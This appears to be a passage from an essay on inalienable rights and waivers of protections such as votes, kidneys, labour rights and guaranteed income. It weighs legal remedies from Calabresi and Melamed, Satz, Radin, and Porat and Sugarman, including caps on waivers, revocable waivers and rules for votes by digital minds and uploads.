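| Slavery contract | No | Sometimes | Free workers, through competition | A large sum at once | Courts refuse to enforce it, and police free anyone a master detains |
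| Labour rights | Usually, by cancelling or quitting | Doubtful if the job depends on it | Other workers, through competition | Extra pay for people who don't mind | Courts ignore the waiver |
| Vote | At the next election, unless the winner changes the rules | Often | Everyone, through cheap buying-up of a collective good | A small payment | The secret ballot hides how people voted |
| Kidney | No | Rarely free of debt | Other poor people, through pressure from having the option | Transplants, and money for sellers nobody is pressing | Hospitals screen donors, though black markets survive |
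| Share of land or wealth | Only if the sale is short | Often hurried | People who keep their shares, because sales weaken their position | A lump sum, and credit | Courts refuse to recognise the sale or let creditors seize the share |
| Being thrown for pay | Yes, on any evening | Yes, by Wackenheim's account | People with dwarfism, through insult to the group | A job and a social life | Mayors stop the show |
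| Iris scan | Hardly, since an iris is permanent | Doubtful | Everyone, through cheap buying-up, if scans come to control votes or incomes | About $50 | Regulators stop the payments or the scans |
| Uploading | Not after a destructive scan | Perhaps, for the dying | Other uploads, through competition from copies | Possibly many years of life | Officials inspect private computers |

Consent settles few of these cases, though people usually argue about it first. Wackenheim probably consented more freely than anyone else in the table and could stop whenever he liked, yet French mayors could ban his work. British workers who signed an opt-out along with their job contract had less of a choice, but their opt-outs were legally valid.

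A more useful question is how many people must sign before others are harmed. Pressure can begin before anyone signs, because a moneylender can demand a kidney as soon as people are able to sell one. A single signature is enough to insult others. Competition grows with each signature, though one may be enough if an employer can copy the upload who agrees. Buying votes may do nothing until the buyer has enough to win, and then it affects everybody at once. People who hold out can also be weakened suddenly once enough of their neighbours have sold, as happened to the Yakima. A limit on how many people may sign can therefore prevent some of these harms but not others.

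### Letting the buyer pay for the damage

A state has options between a free market and a ban. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways for the law to protect what a person holds. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take it without asking if they pay a price the state sets, as a government does when it takes a house to build a road. Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids its sale or sets conditions on it, even if buyer and seller both want to trade.

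A liability rule would fail to protect a floor, because a rich super-beneficiary could take everyone's share by paying the official price. But a state can also use a price to protect third parties. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, and the state could tax the sale by the amount of harm it will do to the neighbours. If the tax would clearly be more than anyone would pay, they think banning the sale is cheaper. They also think that some harms have no acceptable price, such as the distress of people who have to live among slaves. An insult to a group is also a harm with no acceptable price.

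If the woman sells her guaranteed income, the state could charge the buyer the $183,000 that taxpayers would otherwise spend on supporting her. The buyer could then offer her at most about $64,000. If she is as patient as the buyer, that only equals what she loses by selling, so she has no reason to sell. If she has urgent debts, she values the same loss at only about $17,500 and will probably accept. The charge fully protects taxpayers, but it doesn't stop people who need money urgently from selling.

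### Six kinds of restriction

In *Noxious Markets*, Satz (2010) recommends choosing a remedy based on what is wrong with the trade. If people don't understand what they are trading, the state can inform them. If they are so poor that they would accept almost any offer, the state can give them money or other options. Satz would ban a trade if it destroys people's standing as equals.

One possible rule is **no transfer at all**. In Satz's account of the Titanic, passengers could buy a ticket with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. Satz sees no strong reason to stop a well-informed passenger from choosing the cheaper ticket for their own sake. But if cheaper tickets are available, employers can make their staff travel on them, so Satz concludes that equal citizens need some rights that nobody can sign away. A total ban removes that pressure and also prevents buying-up and insult, but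 it leaves the would-be seller as poor as before. Radin's *Market-Inalienability* (1987) calls this a double bind, since a sale may degrade a poor person while a ban keeps them in conditions they think even worse. Radin infers that justice then requires a society to consider redistributing wealth and power, and that the society must still choose a rule for the meantime.

**Gift but not sale** is the rule for kidneys in most countries. It stops buyers from exploiting poverty, but it doesn't stop families from pressing a relative to give. One argument for it is that a market makes gifts less meaningful, because once a pint of blood sells for $50, donating a pint is like giving a stranger $50. Radin calls this the domino theory and doubts that it always holds, because homes are bought and sold, yet many people value theirs for reasons unrelated to the market price.

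Barter fits the rule badly because it is neither a sale for money nor a gift. *Rights for Sale*, by Dagan and Fisher, describes how websites in the 2000 US presidential election encouraged Ralph Nader's supporters in swing states to swap votes with Al Gore's supporters in Republican states. A digital mind could likewise offer someone a lifetime of medical advice in exchange for giving up a protection, so a ban on sales would have to cover barter too.

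The law also sometimes lets people sell something but not give it away. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman 2019) cites a 1985 article on inalienability by the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman, who gives the example of an insolvent firm. The firm may sell its assets but not give them away, because a gift would cheat its creditors. A similar rule could suit dealings with a very persuasive digital mind, because if it talks someone into handing over a month's electricity, the lack of payment is a warning sign.

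**Revocable waivers only.** Porat and Sugarman propose letting people transfer many things they cannot now sell, as long as they keep a right to undo the deal without penalty by returning the payment. They could not sell that right. The law already allows similar reversals in some cases. An accused person can back out of a plea bargain until the court accepts the plea, and American authors can reclaim a copyright during a five-year period that begins 35 years after they sold it. Because a seller who regrets the deal can leave the buyer with a loss, Porat and Sugarman expect buyers to inform sellers better, choose them more carefully and often pay them more. They concede that a higher payment also makes it harder for the seller to back out.

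If sellers must return the payment to revoke a waiver, those who have already spent it, like the father of the sick child, would be trapped in the waiver unless the buyer pays month by month. The right to revoke is also useless once the kidney has been removed, and it does not protect other people while the waiver lasts.

A fixed term gives the buyer some certainty and the seller an end date. It suits Frederick's weak-willed servant. It doesn't help much if the seller has to renew because the buyer by then owns the seller's home. A fixed term also needs a clock that nobody can manipulate, which is hard to arrange for an upload.

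A waiting period guards against haste and gives people time to hear from others. But Porat and Sugarman cite psychological research showing that people consider fewer details when an event seems distant, so a month's wait before signing a contract that takes effect in ten years may achieve little. It would be better to ask for consent again just before the effect becomes final, as Canada normally does with assisted dying. Approval by a tribunal can catch fraud and confusion, but it can't relieve pressure, because creditors can ask why a debtor hasn't applied.

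**A cap on how many people may waive a protection** lets some trade it away while enough others keep the protection to sustain it. This is the only one of the six rules that directly addresses harms that depend on how many people waive.

Radin also proposes limiting a market without closing it, by restricting the people who organise or promote the trade. Radin would decriminalise prostitution but forbid pimping, recruitment and probably advertising. A state could similarly let people sell a protection for a limited time but forbid anyone to solicit the sale or to pay for referrals, as World proposed to do in Brazil. People who don't want to sell would then receive fewer offers.

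### What a cap of 30% does

Some protections work only if enough people keep them. Satz (2023) gives the example of health insurance in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*. If healthy people may leave the public scheme, those who remain are sicker on average, so premiums rise, more people leave, and premiums rise again. A guaranteed minimum can also lose political support. In the earlier chapter, Satz cites research by Susanna Loeb on states that give every school district the same grant per pupil and let districts raise more money themselves. Rich districts then have less reason to vote for a generous grant. People who had sold their guaranteed income might likewise stop voting to fund it.

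Suppose a basic protection survives only while at least 60% of people keep it, and 10 people in a constant population of 1,000 permanently waive it each year. If waivers were capped at 30% of the population, they would stop after 30 years, leaving 700 people with the protection, 100 more than it needs to survive. Without a cap, 600 people would still have it after 40 years, and the next waiver would end it for everyone.

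The places go to whoever signs in the first thirty years. A child born in year 15 turns 18 in year 33 and finds none left. People in urgent need will tend to sign early, and a buyer can hurry the rest by telling them that only a few places remain. If more people apply than the cap allows, the buyer can choose those who ask for the least money. A lottery would ignore need, and it would be fairer between generations only if the state held back places for people not yet born. The state could reserve places for people with a particular reason, such as those who are dying, but then someone would have to judge the reasons.

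The pace of waivers matters too. The example assumes ten a year, but a digital mind could make an attractive offer to all 1,000 people one morning and fill the 300 places by evening. An annual limit of ten would leave time to see the effects and correct the cap.

The places under the cap could also fill unevenly. If all 300 people who waived the minimum wage worked in an occupation of 400, three quarters of that occupation would have given it up, and the national margin of 10% would not protect the other 100. The cap would have to apply separately to each group in which people compete or share control.

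Revocable waivers may make a cap unnecessary. If 10 people waive a protection each year and 5% of those with a waiver cancel it, the total levels off at 200, where new waivers equal cancellations, and never reaches 300. If waivers instead expire after five years and nobody renews, at most 50 people are without the protection at any time.

Votes need a stricter rule, because it matters what happens to a protection after its holder gives it up. Suppose that abolishing the floor takes 501 of 1,000 votes. If 300 people stop voting, abolition needs 501 of the other 700 votes, or 72%. If the 300 votes instead pass to a digital mind that wants abolition, abolition needs only 201 of the other 700, or 29%.

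A cap on how many people may waive a protection does little about pressure until it is reached. Until then, a creditor can demand that a debtor waive the protection. Once the cap is reached, everyone still protected can truthfully say that they can't. No cap above zero answers the objection that even a single waiver insults a whole group.

### The four offers under these rules

Of the four offers, lifelong support for lifelong obedience is best suited to a revocable waiver, with support paid as the service continues and a ban on locked doors and on treaty bots built to hold people. A fixed term would cover the servant who wants help in staying. Block would still object that under these rules no buyer will pay for the sick child's cure. Someone who accepts Mill's argument would reply that a society rich enough to produce such buyers can pay for the cure. But if the society doesn't pay, the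 inalienability rule keeps the father free and leaves the child without the cure.

Vote selling is the clearest case for a complete ban. A waiting period or a tribunal would make no difference, because every seller may be calm, informed and right that their own vote won't matter. Letting a digital mind cast someone's ballot without paying them would require both a right to cancel and a cap on the number of votes it can hold. Freiman could accept a limit on how many votes a buyer may purchase and still ask why citizens may not sell their votes below that limit. His disagreement with Archer and Wilson is partly about which side has to justify its rule.

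A guaranteed share is easier to divide, because people can sell what it yields each month and keep the entitlement. The hard case is someone patient and well informed, with other savings, who wants the whole sum now. If the buyer pays for any later support, taxpayers lose nothing, and a defender of free contract would say no one is harmed. A defender of inalienability would answer that the rule must also cover sellers with urgent debts, and that courts can't reliably tell them apart from patient ones. Radin makes this kind of argument for banning some sales altogether when coerced sales are common and hard to detect. Such a ban makes the patient seller give up a good bargain for the sake of others, and the argument for it is weaker wherever a simple check, such as a look at the seller's debts, would tell the two kinds of seller apart.

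Under the fourth offer, uploading in return for one's protections, consent to the scan and consent to later control need different rules. A state that permits assisted dying could allow the scan after a waiting period if the person consents again just before it. It could then let the upload make only revocable waivers and give every copy its own right to leave. A cap on human signatories would be pointless if an employer could copy one of them a million times, so any cap would have to count running copies. A defender of free contract can still object that some provider would have uploaded a dying woman in return for permanent rights over her, and that the rule therefore killed her. There is no evidence yet on whether providers would accept repayment over time instead.

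Knowing the facts about competition, pressure and credit would narrow these disputes, because most defenders of free contract accept limits on contracts that injure third parties. One dispute would remain, over whether to enforce a well-informed person's promise to bind themselves permanently when nobody else is affected. Block would enforce it and Mill would not.

### Who may change the rule

These restrictions last only as long as the laws that impose them. If a majority votes to let people sell a protection, everyone loses the assurance that their neighbours can't sell it, even those who voted against the change and keep their own protection. In Feinberg's terms, the state has annulled that assurance for the people who voted no, since they never chose to give it up.

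Calabresi and Melamed compare a bill of rights to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted. They call this self-paternalism and think it is consistent with respecting people's own judgment, because the same people choose the restraint and live under it. The comparison fits a country less well, because the people who pass a bill of rights also bind the minority who opposed it and everyone born later.

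A vote that included digital minds would raise a different problem. If their votes could remove a protection that most humans wanted to keep, they would override the floor without any human having waived it. A floor therefore needs a separate count of human votes, and a rule on whether that count includes uploads and their copies.

Requiring a large majority protects better against a passing mood than against a buyer who makes Dal Bó's offer. A secret ballot, a ban on buying votes in that referendum, and a second vote some years later would be harder to get around. The interval would let people see what had happened elsewhere, and a buyer would have to succeed twice.

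The kind of waiver that the majority permits matters as much as the size of the majority. Suppose a country of 1,000 people permits waivers for ten years and then repeals the law. If the waivers were revocable, people can take their protections back. If they were permanent, and 10 people signed each year, 100 are still bound after the repeal. The later majority could cancel their contracts, but buyers would then demand compensation, or would have paid less from the start because they expected cancellation. An electorate can therefore try revocable waivers and undo the results more easily than it can with permanent ones.

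Some constitutions contain a principle that no majority can change. Germany's forbids amendments that affect the principle that human dignity is inviolable. This protects people from a bought referendum, but judges still decide what dignity requires, as they did in Wackenheim's case without a public vote. A permanent ban also binds later generations somewhat as a slavery contract binds a person's older self, because it settles the question before they can learn from experience. People in 2100 may understand uploading contracts much better than anyone does now.

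A country could instead make the rule easier to tighten than to loosen. A simple majority could restore a protection or shorten the permitted terms, while permitting a new kind of waiver would take two large majorities several years apart. But tightening also harms some people. Most voters will never need to sell a kidney, and few have dwarfism, so a simple majority could take away someone else's best option without losing anything itself. People who might want that option would need a formal say before the vote and a guaranteed replacement for what they lose.
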